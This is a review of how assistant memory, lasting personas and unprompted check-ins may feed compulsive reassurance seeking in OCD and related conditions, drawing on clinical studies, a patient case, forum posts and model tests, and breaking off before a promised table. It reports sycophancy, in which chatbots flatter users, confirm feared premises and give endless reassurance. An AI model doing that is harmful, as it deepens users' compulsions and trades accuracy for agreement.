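# Memory, lasting personas and check-ins in AI assistants: risks for people with compulsive conditions

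## Compulsive behaviour and the assistant features that persist

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. In their first years, they kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 their makers have added a stored record of the user, a more consistent personality, and messages that the assistant sends without being asked. Companion apps, whose main purpose is an ongoing social or romantic relationship with an AI character, have offered some of these features for longer.

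An assistant that remembers the user, keeps the same persona and sometimes messages first is convenient for most people, but it could make compulsions easier to repeat for people who have them. A compulsion is a repeated act or mental ritual that a person feels driven to perform, usually to relieve distress. Compulsions are central to obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and its related disorders, and something similar appears in eating disorders with ritualised behaviour and in addictive behaviour. "Compulsive conditions" here covers all of these, though they are not one diagnosis. Few studies have tested how these assistant features affect people with these diagnoses, so much of the argument relies on older clinical research into why compulsions last.

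### One fear and why it returns

Suppose a man leaves for work and, halfway to the station, thinks he may have left the front door unlocked. Nearly everyone has had this thought, and usually it fades. In OCD it is an obsession, an unwanted thought that keeps coming back and causes distress. He pictures a burglary that would be his fault. He walks home and tries the handle, which is the compulsion. The door is locked and his distress drops. Then, back on the pavement, he wonders whether he turned the key all the way, or loosened something by rattling the handle. He goes back, or rings his wife to ask if she heard the lock click.

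Relief keeps the checking going. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: a behaviour grows stronger because it removes something unpleasant. ("Negative" refers to the removal, not to punishment.) Checking the door took his anxiety away, so the urge to check is stronger next time. It also kept him from finding out what would have happened if he had kept walking. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, describes both effects: the drop in anxiety is temporary, and in the long run the habit stops the person from learning that the feared outcome does not come.

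The phone call to his wife is reassurance seeking. He wants her to confirm that what he fears isn't true, so that his doubt will end. Her answer tells him nothing new, since he tried the handle himself two minutes ago, but it passes part of the responsibility to her. If she says the door is locked and a burglar gets in, the fault is no longer his alone. Earlier interview and questionnaire research that Haciomeroglu reviews found that reassurance lowered patients' anxiety but also raised their urge to ask for more. The same patients reported a stronger urge when nobody would reassure them, so refusing is also hard on them, at least at first.

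Haciomeroglu's study gave questionnaires to 53 patients with OCD and 591 university students and staff. One scale asked how many times people sought the same reassurance, where 2 meant "twice or three times" and 3 meant "four to six times". The patients averaged 2.44 and the comparison group 1.74. This is a fairly modest difference of degree, since people without OCD also ask more than once. Patients with more severe symptoms also took more care over how they sought reassurance. Because everyone answered only once, the data cannot show whether severe symptoms lead to the asking or the asking worsens the symptoms. Haciomeroglu thinks both happen, in a vicious circle.

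When his wife answers, she is taking part in the ritual. Clinicians call this accommodation, and it is usually meant kindly. In *Reassurance Robots*, a study of OCD and generative AI, Barkhuff (2026) lists reassurance, hearing confessions and helping with decisions as forms of accommodation, and notes that it tends to make symptoms worse, just as a person's own compulsions do. Relatives at least limit how much they accommodate, because they get tired or annoyed, or hang up.

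The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention (ERP), works against the circle by having a person face the feared situation and refrain from the compulsion. The man locks his door once, walks to the station, and neither goes back nor rings home. His distress rises and he tolerates it. In the current account of why this helps, set out by Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, exposure builds a second link, between leaving the house and nothing much happening. With practice, this link comes to suppress the old one between leaving the house and disaster, though it does not erase it. The second link is built by the gap between what the patient predicted and what happened, so he has to remain uncertain long enough to register that gap.

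This is why therapists withhold reassurance and often coach the family to do the same. If his wife tells him at minute five that the door is fine, the uncertainty ends before he has learned anything from it. He concludes that the day was safe because she said so, and tomorrow he will need her to say so again. Zaboski and colleagues, who work in psychiatry at Yale, use the term "friction" for the delay, cost and doubt that normally limit how much reassurance a person can get. They add that an environment that never answers anything would be no better, and that setting the right amount of friction takes clinical judgement.

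An assistant in the wife's place cannot see the door, but it can explain how a deadbolt works, point out that people remember routine actions badly, and say that the door is almost certainly locked, at any hour and as often as he likes. Zaboski and colleagues reason that this is accommodation by a machine. They acknowledge that they are reasoning from similarity, because no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning that ERP depends on.

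The content of the answers also matters, because models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Training is probably part of the cause, since developers tune models on human ratings and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Zaboski and colleagues cite earlier work that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task. For a person with OCD, it could go wrong in two ways. The model may give the reassurance the person wants, such as "yes, it's locked", or it may accept the premise of the fear. If asked whether touching a door handle could transmit HIV, a sycophantic model might list unlikely routes of infection, which the user would take as confirmation of the threat. Good therapy would instead arrange for the user to see the feared prediction fail.

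Makers also have a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in place. In a paper in *Science*, users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the models that gave them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

### Three conditions that differ

The locked door is an example of OCD, the condition that best fits the mechanism. The act relieves distress, and the person usually does not want to be doing it. Insight varies, but many people with OCD can say in a calm moment that the fifth check was pointless. Many of them would be grateful for a tool that made the fifth check harder.

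Eating disorders can differ from compulsive door-checking in whether the person wants to stop. A person with anorexia nervosa may weigh every portion, count every calorie and exercise to a fixed rule. As with door-checking, breaking the rule brings anxiety that the ritual then relieves. But she often values the goal. If thinness or self-control feels like an achievement and part of who she is, she won't want anyone to interrupt the ritual. (Many people who binge eat, however, want very much to stop.) A person with anorexia may ask an assistant for what looks like ordinary help with a diet, and may ask it to keep her to that diet.

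Addictive behaviour mixes reward with relief. A gambler plays at first because winning is exciting, which is positive reinforcement. Later the same gambler may play mainly to escape a low mood or a craving, which is negative reinforcement. Both can operate in one evening. A long conversation with a companion character can likewise be both a pleasure and a way to avoid feeling lonely, and an observer cannot tell which from the number of hours spent.

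These differences limit how widely the evidence applies. Zaboski and colleagues confine their framework to OCD and closely related disorders, and they expect it to fit less well as disorders differ more from OCD. It fits fairly well for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, because a person can upload a photograph and repeatedly ask for a verdict. It fits less well for compulsive hair-pulling and skin-picking, because the relief comes mostly from the physical act and a chatbot can supply less of it. Since the argument weakens this quickly within one family of disorders, extending it to anorexia or to compulsive use of a companion app needs separate evidence.

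Many people have OCD, and much of it goes unrecognised. Barkhuff cites earlier US figures showing that 2.3% of the population have OCD at some point in their lives and that about half of those with the disorder report serious impairment. The average gap between first symptoms and diagnosis is often more than ten years, and one recent report found that up to 75% of cases are undetected or undiagnosed. OpenAI says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If they resemble the US population, about 2.3 million in every hundred million have OCD at some point in their lives, and as many as three quarters of them may have no diagnosis to mention to a doctor or an assistant.

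### How memory, personas and check-ins work

A language model produces each reply from the text in its input, and the conversation does not change the model. (A company may use chats to train a later model, but that is a separate process.) Products provide persistent memory by storing text outside the model and putting some of it into the input of later conversations. This stored text comes in roughly three forms.

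The simplest form of memory is a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory has developed, dates the first version to April 2024. That version wrote notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. The notes also went out of date, so a user who had returned from Singapore long ago might still get restaurant tips for it.

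Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process, called "dreaming", that reviews many past conversations and writes what seems useful into a summary profile. OpenAI rebuilt the memory system around this process in 2026. The newer version revises entries over time and records details that a user mentioned in passing and never asked it to keep.

The third form is retrieval, in which the product searches old chats for passages relevant to the new message and adds them to the input. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this kind of search for paying users, along with a separate store of short topic files that Claude writes during the conversation.

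For the man with the door, a saved fact might read "checks the front door several times before leaving". A profile might record that he is often anxious about the house in the evening and likes short, direct answers. Retrieval might bring up last Tuesday's exchange about the same lock, including the answer that calmed him. In each case the model receives a few extra lines of text, which don't determine how it will use them. It could point out that this is the fourth such question in a week and that the asking may be the problem, or it could give him the short, direct "yes" that fits his profile. A system without memory could produce either reply only by luck.

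OpenAI judges its assistant's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. These aims are sensible for someone buying camera equipment, one of the company's examples, but a memory could meet all three while carrying forward a preference for reassurance without caveats.

The following description of the assistants' persistent features at the end of 2026 is based on their makers' own pages. These are OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's help page, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and two product announcements, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

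| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Saved memories, which the user requests or the system adds | Topic files, which the system writes during chats | Facts, interests and preferences, plus the user's own instructions |
| Summary profile | Memory summary, which the system keeps updating | A summary for each project; otherwise the list of topics | Memory summary |
| Use of old chats | Yes, where the setting is on | Yes, by search, on paid plans | Yes, where the setting is on |
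| Health and other sensitive matters | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Stay out unless the user opts in | May shape personalised answers |
| Starting position | Varies by plan and region | On for Free, Pro and Max plans | On by default at the UK launch |

A mention of OCD or an eating disorder is health information, so it falls under the table's row on sensitive matters. Claude's memory should leave it out by default, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's may keep and use it. Leaving it out is safer for privacy, but less clearly safer for someone with a compulsion, because the memory may still hold harmless-looking details about locks, portions or running distances.

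Users choose less of what is stored in memory than the settings pages suggest. CJR reports an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people. The system had created 96% of the entries without a user request, and about 28% contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive. The entries came from GPT-4o, an older model, so the proportions may have changed since.

Removing a memory can take several steps. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a topic but does not delete the source. All three products also offer a temporary or incognito chat that adds nothing to memory. These modes protect privacy, and they also suit a person who is ashamed of asking. People with OCD often seek reassurance covertly, as Zaboski and colleagues note, and the system cannot recognise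 a pattern in questions that someone asks only in temporary chats.

Persona continuity is a separate feature in which an assistant keeps the same name, manner and apparent shared history from one conversation to the next. Developers usually produce it by including a fixed description of the character in the input each time, and often add a fixed voice or picture. Memory supplies the shared history, but memory and a persona can exist separately. An assistant may store a long file on a user without having a particular character, and a character may greet every user in the same warm tone with no record of any of them. In companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, the character is the product. General assistants have adopted some of this continuity. ChatGPT's custom instructions let a user set how it responds, and Gemini keeps a user's instructions until the user deletes them. The clearest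 case is the "dot", an always-on agent that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot has its own profile and uses the same memory whether its owner reaches it in the app or by text message.

Dots also have the third feature, the check-in, a message that the system sends without being asked. This is technically simple. A timer or an outside event, such as a new email, starts the model without a message from the user, and the product delivers the result as a notification, a card or a text. OpenAI's first large step toward check-ins was Pulse, previewed for Pro subscribers in September 2025. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) describes it as an app that draws on the user's chats, email and calendar to do research by itself and presents the results as cards. Dots go further. On October 28, 2026, OpenAI began a US test in which they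 text their owners "proactively" with updates that may be relevant. On December 2 it opened dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask".

The examples in that announcement are practical: a rise in an internet bill, a price cut on a television, a clash in a volunteer rota. None of them is a question about how the user is feeling. Gemini's scheduled actions are even less like check-ins, because they carry out the user's instructions. Messages in which a character says it has missed the user are, for now, found mainly in companion apps, and evidence about one kind of message may not apply to the other.

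### Two meanings of "risk multiplier"

People who worry about these features sometimes call them a risk multiplier for vulnerable users. The phrase can mean two things, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an assistant without memory worsens compulsive behaviour in 1% of ordinary users and 10% of those with a compulsive condition, and its maker then adds memory.

On the first meaning, memory multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor. With a factor of 1.5, the figure for ordinary users rises from 1% to 1.5% and the figure for vulnerable users rises from 10% to 15%. The added harm is half a percentage point for ordinary users and five points for vulnerable users, ten times as much, but only because vulnerable users started from a higher risk.

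On the second meaning, it does. The ordinary figure again rises from 1% to 1.5%, but the vulnerable figure rises from 10% to 30%. The vulnerable figure has tripled while the ordinary one has grown by half, so some feature of the condition must be interacting with some feature of the product. If the locked-door mechanism is right, we should expect this, because relief that strengthens the urge to ask should do more damage where the urge is already strong.

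If the first meaning is correct, a general improvement that cuts everyone's risk by a third cancels the effect of memory in both groups. If the second is correct, the same improvement still leaves vulnerable users with a 20% risk, twice their original risk, so they also need separate protection.

The two meanings are hard to tell apart in a study that pools all users. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 users are vulnerable, with the same invented rates. Before memory is introduced, there are 1,180 cases of harm. Afterwards there are 1,770 under the first meaning and 2,070 under the second, so the overall risk grows by a factor of 1.5 or about 1.75. A noisy survey could easily miss that difference, even though harm among vulnerable users is twice as common in the second case as in the first.

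Sorting users by diagnosis helps, but under-diagnosis makes it less accurate. If three-quarters of the vulnerable users have no diagnosis, the study counts 1,500 of them as ordinary. On the second meaning, where a feature is especially dangerous to a few people, the "ordinary" group then shows a ratio of about 1.7 instead of the true 1.5, and the feature looks mildly bad for everyone. Evidence from the cases is needed to tell which pattern holds, if either does. A feature might also leave the risk unchanged, or lower it for a user whose stored instructions tell the assistant to stop answering.

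## Reassurance seeking with chatbots: a patient and a hundred forum posts

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a real patient who came to use ChatGPT much as the invented man with the front door might. "Hailey", as Armstrong calls her, is in her mid-twenties and has major depression and generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent worry about many everyday things. She does not have OCD. Medication and therapy keep her symptoms fairly well under control, and she finished university and held a job without serious difficulty. But she has long doubted her own judgement, and she often asked other people for reassurance before she used a chatbot.

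### Hailey's two years with ChatGPT

In the summer of 2024, Hailey's boss recommended ChatGPT to the staff to keep the tone of customer emails professional and consistent. Over the next two years she started using it for text messages, job applications, arguments with friends and guesses about the future. She told her clinicians that she used it for about 90% of her professional emails. She used it several times a day while she was applying to graduate school or going through a breakup, but could go days without it in calmer periods. She presumably still had emails to write during those periods, which suggests that uncertainty drove her use more than workload did.

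In many of the email sessions, Hailey would ask for a draft that made her sound neither "underachieving" nor "over the top", ask whether it read as aggressive, change something, and then ask "How about now?" Each answer applied to only one version of the email, so every edit raised the question again. She also uploaded screenshots of a text conversation and asked whether a new partner was losing interest, which ChatGPT had no way of knowing.

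She also asked it to predict whether graduate schools would accept her, and whether she should have heard from them by now. The predictions made her more distressed, but she still found it hard to stop asking for them. This is a slight problem for the idea that relief keeps the behaviour going. Armstrong reports that using ChatGPT made Hailey feel more confident in the short term and less confident in the long term, so she may have felt brief relief before the distress, but nobody measured her mood minute by minute to find out.

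Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she sensibly told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers and to tell her "straight up". Some replies then opened with a warning that they would be hard for her to read, which she took as a sign of honesty. But she kept asking for confirmation, with questions such as "Are you just saying that?" Her instruction had given her one more thing to check, and no reply could have settled it, because she could not tell an honest blunt answer from one that was blunt only because she had asked for bluntness.

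By then she had started to treat ChatGPT as an authority on how other people would see her. At university she had been proud of her essays, some of which she wrote in a few hours after a night out, but now she would stare at the screen, unable to write a sentence. When asked in therapy whether she had lost the skill or the confidence, she said, after some thought, that it was the confidence. She still planned birthdays and chose presents without help, because she trusted her own taste.

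Armstrong thinks the patient kept asking because nothing stopped her. Friends and relatives might have noticed that their answers were making her worse, or at least grown tired of giving them. ChatGPT was always available and usually agreeable. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (Friars and Flynn, 2025), a short letter by two psychiatrists in Dublin, makes the same argument about OCD, based on clinical opinion rather than data. It traces reassurance seeking from relatives to Google and then to chatbots, which adapt their replies to each new wording of the question and give none of the social cues that "enough is enough".

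Hailey's case is good evidence that this pattern can occur, but weak evidence about what caused it. Armstrong relied on routine clinical care and Hailey's own account, and did not use questionnaires to compare her anxiety or reliance on ChatGPT at the start and end. Clinicians have no widely accepted scale for such reliance. Armstrong says the report cannot establish that ChatGPT changed her confidence. In the same two years, Hailey applied to graduate school and her relationship ended, either of which could make an anxious person seek more reassurance from anyone. She also noticed the problem herself and raised it in therapy unprompted, which she could do partly because she remembered managing without AI until adulthood. Armstrong suspects that someone who started younger would find this harder.

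### What people with OCD describe

To see how this looks in OCD, Barkhuff read posts on a large Reddit forum for people with the disorder. She searched it for "AI" and "ChatGPT", sorted the results by relevance, and kept the first 100 that were on topic and did not come from a self-declared minor. Her paper dates the collection to January 2025, but seven of the posts are from 2026, so the year is probably a mistake. She classed 35 posts as describing obsessions about AI, 31 as describing compulsions involving AI, and 38 as other discussion, with a few posts in more than one group.

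Most of the obsessions have little to do with using an assistant. Sixteen of the 35 posts concern existential fears, such as AI destroying the world, and several writers were terrified that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of using AI to cheat. The compulsions are closer to Hailey's case. People asked for reassurance, confessed things, or had the chatbot make decisions for them. Many used the clinical terms, knew they were performing a compulsion, and asked the forum how to stop.

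Some of the writers had moved their questions from people to the chatbot. One wrote that friends probably thought the OCD had improved, because they no longer heard the strange thoughts that now went to ChatGPT. A 23-year-old who asked the chatbot what to study, and even what to do in old age, guessed that they would otherwise ask their parents. (Barkhuff rephrased every quotation to keep the writers from being traced, so the exact wording is not reliable.) This may be a relief for the families, but it also hides the compulsion from the people best placed to notice a relapse.

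People may seek reassurance more often when a chatbot makes asking easy. If they only ask it the questions they would otherwise have asked a parent, it might do no more harm than the parent did. A few posts suggest that some people do ask more. One person began with homework, moved on to what to wear and eat, and ended up using ChatGPT every day. Another said that using ChatGPT felt like an addiction, and that Google also gives reassurance but doesn't address the specifics of a particular fear. None of the writers counted their questions before and after they started using a chatbot, so the posts can't show whether the total went up.

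Shame is another reason to ask a chatbot. Karr, a psychologist who writes for the International OCD Foundation, summarises a study by Parsons and colleagues (2025) of why people choose particular sources of reassurance. People were more likely to turn to another person when they wanted emotional support, and more likely to go online when they felt ashamed or feared being judged. People with OCD reported shame more often. Many obsessions are about sex, violence or blasphemy, and such thoughts are far easier to type than to say to a parent. If this is right, chatbots may attract questions that people have never asked anyone, as well as those that relatives used to answer.

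The posts describe different chatbot behaviour, and not all of them describe harm. One user caught in a loop reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, while another said a chatbot had encouraged the compulsions. Barkhuff does not give the product versions or settings, so we cannot say what made the difference. A third user expected the forum to disapprove but said that reassurance from AI always ended the spiral. Compulsions also bring relief, so this user may be describing a compulsion, though we cannot rule out a real benefit from one sentence on a forum.

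Gupta, Occhino-Moede and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Examining the Roles of Technology Across the Health Care Journey*, based on interviews with 24 adults with OCD. One participant relied heavily on an AI tool for mental health support and rated it well above the professionals, one of whom had been dismissive when making the diagnosis. Many people with OCD wait years for a specialist, so the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often getting no help.

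Barkhuff's study is exploratory, as she says. She coded the posts alone, the sample was not random, and the writers diagnosed themselves or at least reported their own diagnoses. Because she included only posts that mentioned AI, the figure of 31 in 100 can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is among people with OCD. Sun, Pittenger and Ching (2025) found that many users of a large public OCD support forum ask one another to confirm that their symptoms are OCD, and suggest that this may itself be reassurance seeking. Someone who describes compulsive ChatGPT use and asks strangers whether it is making them more anxious could therefore also be seeking reassurance from the forum.

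### Friction and how to measure it

Hailey's friends could have limited her questions in ways that ChatGPT did not. Zaboski and colleagues try to make that difference measurable. They call it friction, and name five properties of a source that determine how much of it a person meets: how quickly an answer arrives, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it is to get, and how many times the source will answer before declining.

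When the man with the door calls his wife, she may not pick up for an hour. When she does, she says she thinks she heard the lock, which is not quite what he wanted, and she doesn't know that today's worry is about the bolt and not the latch. Calling her embarrasses him a little, and after the third call she tells him to stop. An assistant answers in seconds, addresses the bolt, shows no impatience, and will do the same again if he asks. The friction that limits his calls to his wife comes from his surroundings rather than from him. Zaboski and colleagues point out that he may be quite capable of tolerating doubt and still never get to practise it if every question is answered at once.

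They propose three routes by which a chatbot might wear away friction. The most original is exaggerated reassurance. Herring gull chicks peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one, and ethologists call such an exaggeration a supernormal stimulus. On this view, a chatbot's answer is a supernormal version of a relative's because it contains less hesitation and the user can have it rephrased until it matches the doubt exactly. Another route is sycophancy, which can confirm a fear. They call the last digital accommodation. A therapist can teach a husband or wife to stop answering, but a chatbot does not reliably recognise the ritual, and nobody can bring it to a family session.

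The comparison with the gulls is open to question. Hailey kept doubting whether ChatGPT meant what it said, and a person may well find a wife who was standing in the hall more convincing. A chatbot's answers may each reassure less but be much easier to get. Zaboski and colleagues can accommodate this, because their five properties can vary separately, but then "supernormal" would describe the supply of reassurance better than the answers themselves. They also concede that a model that hedges should do less damage. Companies change their models without notice, so two patients who used the same product in the same month may have had quite different experiences.

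To assess a patient, Zaboski's group is developing a clinical interview of 20 to 30 minutes that rates five domains, each from four items scored 0 to 4:

- *Emotional Reliance* covers going to the AI to vent or for company.
- *Reassurance and Checking* covers asking it in order to settle a worry.
- *Anthropomorphic Attribution* is the belief that it has feelings or intentions, where this changes what the patient does, such as apologising to it.
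- *Epistemic Trust* is the weight the patient gives its word against a doctor's or a friend's.
- *Displacement* covers what the patient has given up for it, including people, hobbies and tasks they no longer attempt alone.

The interviewer also notes hours of use and whether the patient uses memory, custom instructions or a named persona, but none of this affects the scores. A translator who uses a model all day and gives up nothing for it should score low. Hailey would probably score high on reassurance, trust and displacement, though her hours in a calm week might look unremarkable. Her case is a fair argument for asking why patients use a chatbot as well as how much.

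The most useful interview question may be how the patient knew when to stop, which Zaboski and colleagues call the stopping rule. Someone who wants ordinary help stops when the task is done, but someone seeking reassurance continues until they reach a certain feeling. Hailey once uploaded an invitation to a formal event and asked what people usually wear to one. If she read the answer and went to find a dress, she was getting help. With her emails, though, she stopped when the wording felt safe. The same test applies to therapy homework. Using a chatbot once to draft a list of exposure exercises is useful, but a patient who revises the list until it feels "just right" has probably developed a new ritual.

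This stopping rule is hard to apply to writing, because most writers stop when a draft feels good enough. Zaboski and colleagues offer three other signs that the use is healthy: the feared outcome remains uncertain afterwards, the patient can gradually do without the model, and the use follows a plan agreed with the therapist. They would still worry about anyone who fails the stopping rule, whatever the other signs. It is unknown whether clinicians using these signs would sort real patients consistently.

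What makes the framework more than a set of labels is that its authors say what would prove them wrong. They make six predictions.

| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns sooner after a chatbot's reassurance than after a person's | Compare matched episodes in the same patients, with brief questionnaires through the day | The urge returns no sooner after the chatbot's |
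| Speed, certainty, close fit and repeatability produce the effect, whoever answers | Vary each property while the answers all come through one channel | The properties make no difference, or the source still matters once they are equal |
| Sycophantic answers weaken what a patient learns from exposure | Give a validating or a non-committal reply between the patient's prediction and the outcome | Patients learn equally well with either reply |
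| Reducing AI reassurance helps as much as reducing family accommodation | Add response prevention for AI use to ERP for a random half of the patients who seek a lot of AI reassurance | The addition brings no benefit over ERP alone |
| AI use explains some of the results of ERP that patients' adherence does not | Follow ERP patients weekly, allowing for homework and effort in sessions | No link remains once adherence is taken into account |
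| The purpose of AI use predicts the results of ERP better than the amount | Compare the five domain ratings with counts of queries and minutes | The counts predict as well or better |

All six are untested. The interview is also unproven. Research has not yet shown whether two clinicians would give the same patient the same ratings, or whether the five domains are distinct. A study of both questions has begun.

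The trial of response prevention for AI use has no group that reduces family accommodation, so it could show that the addition helps but not that it helps as much as reducing accommodation would. The comparison of purpose with amount matters most of these tests, because if a simple count of queries predicted recovery as well as their purpose did, clinicians could skip the interview and look at the usage log.

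The prediction about adherence matters for existing research. A patient in a trial of ERP might do every exposure exercise and then ask a chatbot whether the feared thing will happen. Unless the researchers had asked about AI use, they would see that the treatment failed but not why.

### Why checking breeds doubt

Part of this argument has experimental support. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt gave healthy volunteers a virtual gas stove with six rings. On each trial, the volunteers turned three rings on, turned them off, and checked that they were off. After the first trial, they said which rings they had just checked and rated how vivid and detailed the memory was and how much they trusted it. One group then did about twenty more rounds on the stove, while the other did the same with virtual light bulbs. Finally, both groups checked the stove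 again and answered the same questions.

The participants who had repeatedly checked the stove remembered the right rings about as well as before, but their memories were much less vivid and detailed, and they had less confidence in them. The light-bulb group showed no such drop. Van den Hout and Kindt argue that repetition makes the act familiar, so people stop taking in what they see. They know that they checked but can't clearly picture this particular check, so they doubt it. The researchers conclude that checking fosters the doubt it was meant to remove.

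Other laboratories have replicated this result many times. Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006), in *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, repeated the experiment with students and a real kitchen stove. Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, pooled 28 experiments with more than 1,600 participants. Confidence fell by almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation more after relevant checking than after irrelevant checking, a large effect. Accuracy also fell, by about a third of a standard deviation. Abbasi Jondani, Yazdkhasti and Abedi (2023), in *Memory confidence and memory accuracy deterioration following repeated checking*, found a nearly identical effect on confidence and a smaller one on accuracy. They also found that more checks were associated with a greater loss of confidence. Unlike the 2017 team, they saw signs that journals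 had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

Only 93 of the participants in the 2017 analysis had OCD, but the effect does seem to hold for people with the condition. *Perseveration causes automatization of checking behavior in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Dek, van den Hout and colleagues, 2015) found it in patients and healthy people alike. This suggests that people with OCD can distrust their memory without it being faulty, perhaps simply because they check more. Distrust can also lead to checking. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment by Cuttler and colleagues in which people whose confidence in their memory had been lowered felt more doubt and a stronger urge to check. Checking and distrust can therefore reinforce each other, though this loop may reset between episodes. *Check, check, double check* (Toffolo, van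 den Hout and colleagues, 2016) found that confidence fell during each session of checking and recovered in the break between sessions.

Chatbots complicate this because they keep a written record. The man on the pavement has only a faded memory of the door handle, but if he had asked ChatGPT about the lock at 8.10, he could scroll up and read what it said. That could spare some people from asking again, but for others the answer could become one more thing to check. He might reread it to see whether it said "locked" or "almost certainly locked", or whether he had mentioned the bolt. Van den Hout and colleagues list rereading a text among the typical repetitions of people with OCD, along with staring at a light switch, and say that such people may come to doubt whether they have understood the words at all.

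The nearest evidence comes from messages between people. *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* (Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same 24 interviews as Gupta and colleagues. Participants said the permanence of emails and chat messages fed their worries about how others would interpret them, and that they compulsively reread what they had sent. One went back to a workplace chat several times to check whether a colleague could find anything in it inappropriate. The paper also cites a published case of a patient who feared having posted something shameful online and recorded the screen to check later, creating the kind of record that a chatbot saves automatically.

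People can also come to fear the saved chats themselves. One forum user in Barkhuff's study found that confessing to ChatGPT helped, then realised that the conversations were not private. The user wanted to delete them but had already deleted the email address attached to the account, and panicked. Feeling anonymous makes it easier to confess a shameful thought to a chatbot, but that feeling fades once the person remembers that the chat is saved.

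These are reasons to think that a saved history could feed checking, but they don't establish that it does. People in the stove experiments had to rely on memory and had no transcript to reread. A fairly simple study could compare people who can reread a reassuring answer with people who see it only once, and measure how soon each group wants to ask again.

### Constant availability or memory?

A chat history is also different from persistent memory, which is stored for the model to use. Hailey could have scrolled back through her old emails with memory switched off, and a model could use a stored profile that she never looked at.

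Most of what Armstrong describes does not require persistent memory. The "How about now?" loop takes place within one conversation, where the model can still access the earlier drafts. Hailey supplied the background herself by pasting in emails and screenshots. She kept coming back because ChatGPT was available at any hour and kept answering. Barkhuff's forum posters similarly say that it answers anything in detail and is hard to stop using.

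The dates do not settle whether memory played a part. ChatGPT had a simple memory from April 2024, shortly before Hailey started, and a much fuller one from April 2025, partway through the two years. Her reliance grew as the memory improved, but the breakup and the applications fell in the same period, and Armstrong does not record whether memory was switched on. Eighteen of Barkhuff's 100 posts date from 2021 to 2023, before ChatGPT had any persistent memory. If some of them describe reassurance seeking, people were doing it without memory, but she does not break down the types of post by year.

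Imagining Hailey's case without constant availability, and then without memory, gives a rough idea of how much each mattered. If ChatGPT had limited her to five questions a day, the email loops would have ended quickly, whatever it remembered about her. If instead it had forgotten her every night, she would have had to explain the boyfriend again each morning, which might have put her off now and then. In Zaboski and colleagues' terms, memory makes asking easier and improves the fit of the answer, but has little effect on speed. On this evidence, constant availability probably accounts for most of what happened to her, and memory added an unknown amount.

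Memory could also reduce reassurance seeking. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots should stop answering a question that a user asks repeatedly. If the user opens a new chat each time, a chatbot can do this only if it keeps some information from earlier chats.

Neither Armstrong nor Barkhuff set out to separate the two features. In *OCD, Suicide, AI*, Smith is recruiting people for a larger survey on whether those with OCD use AI for reassurance and whether this use is associated with worse symptoms. A link would not show which came first or what role memory played. Zaboski and colleagues propose an experiment on the properties of answers that would come closer to isolating the effect of memory, because it includes a comparison between generic replies and replies tailored to the person. But it leaves out the effort of asking, which memory changes most plainly. The experiment could easily include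 this by giving half of the participants an assistant that already has their situation on file and having the other half type it out again each time.

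## Experiments on how assistants answer with and without memory

Researchers have mostly studied the assistant rather than what happens to the person using it, by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. This is cheaper, needs no patients, and lets them switch memory on and off while keeping the question the same. These tests can show whether memory makes a model more likely to reassure or agree, but not whether the extra reassurance makes anyone's compulsions worse.

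### Replies to reassurance seeking without memory

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) tested how four models reply to a stranger who wants reassurance. Wang collected about 1,900 posts from Reddit forums on anxiety, OCD, relationships, careers and similar subjects, and used GPT-5.4 to identify those that sought reassurance. A post qualified if it described a perceived threat and showed at least one other sign, such as a demand for certainty or a doubt that persisted after earlier reassurance. Ordinary requests for information and plain venting did not count. Three people independently classified 100 of the posts, and agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as with one another.

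Wang took 360 of the 959 posts that qualified. A third were about threats to health or safety, a third about decisions, and a third about relationships or being a bad person. Four models answered every post once, with no memory and only a minimal instruction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are commercial, while Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

GPT-5.4 then checked each of the 1,440 replies for eight behaviours and could mark several in one reply. In Wang's scheme, the first four behaviours in this table reinforce reassurance seeking and the last four help interrupt it.

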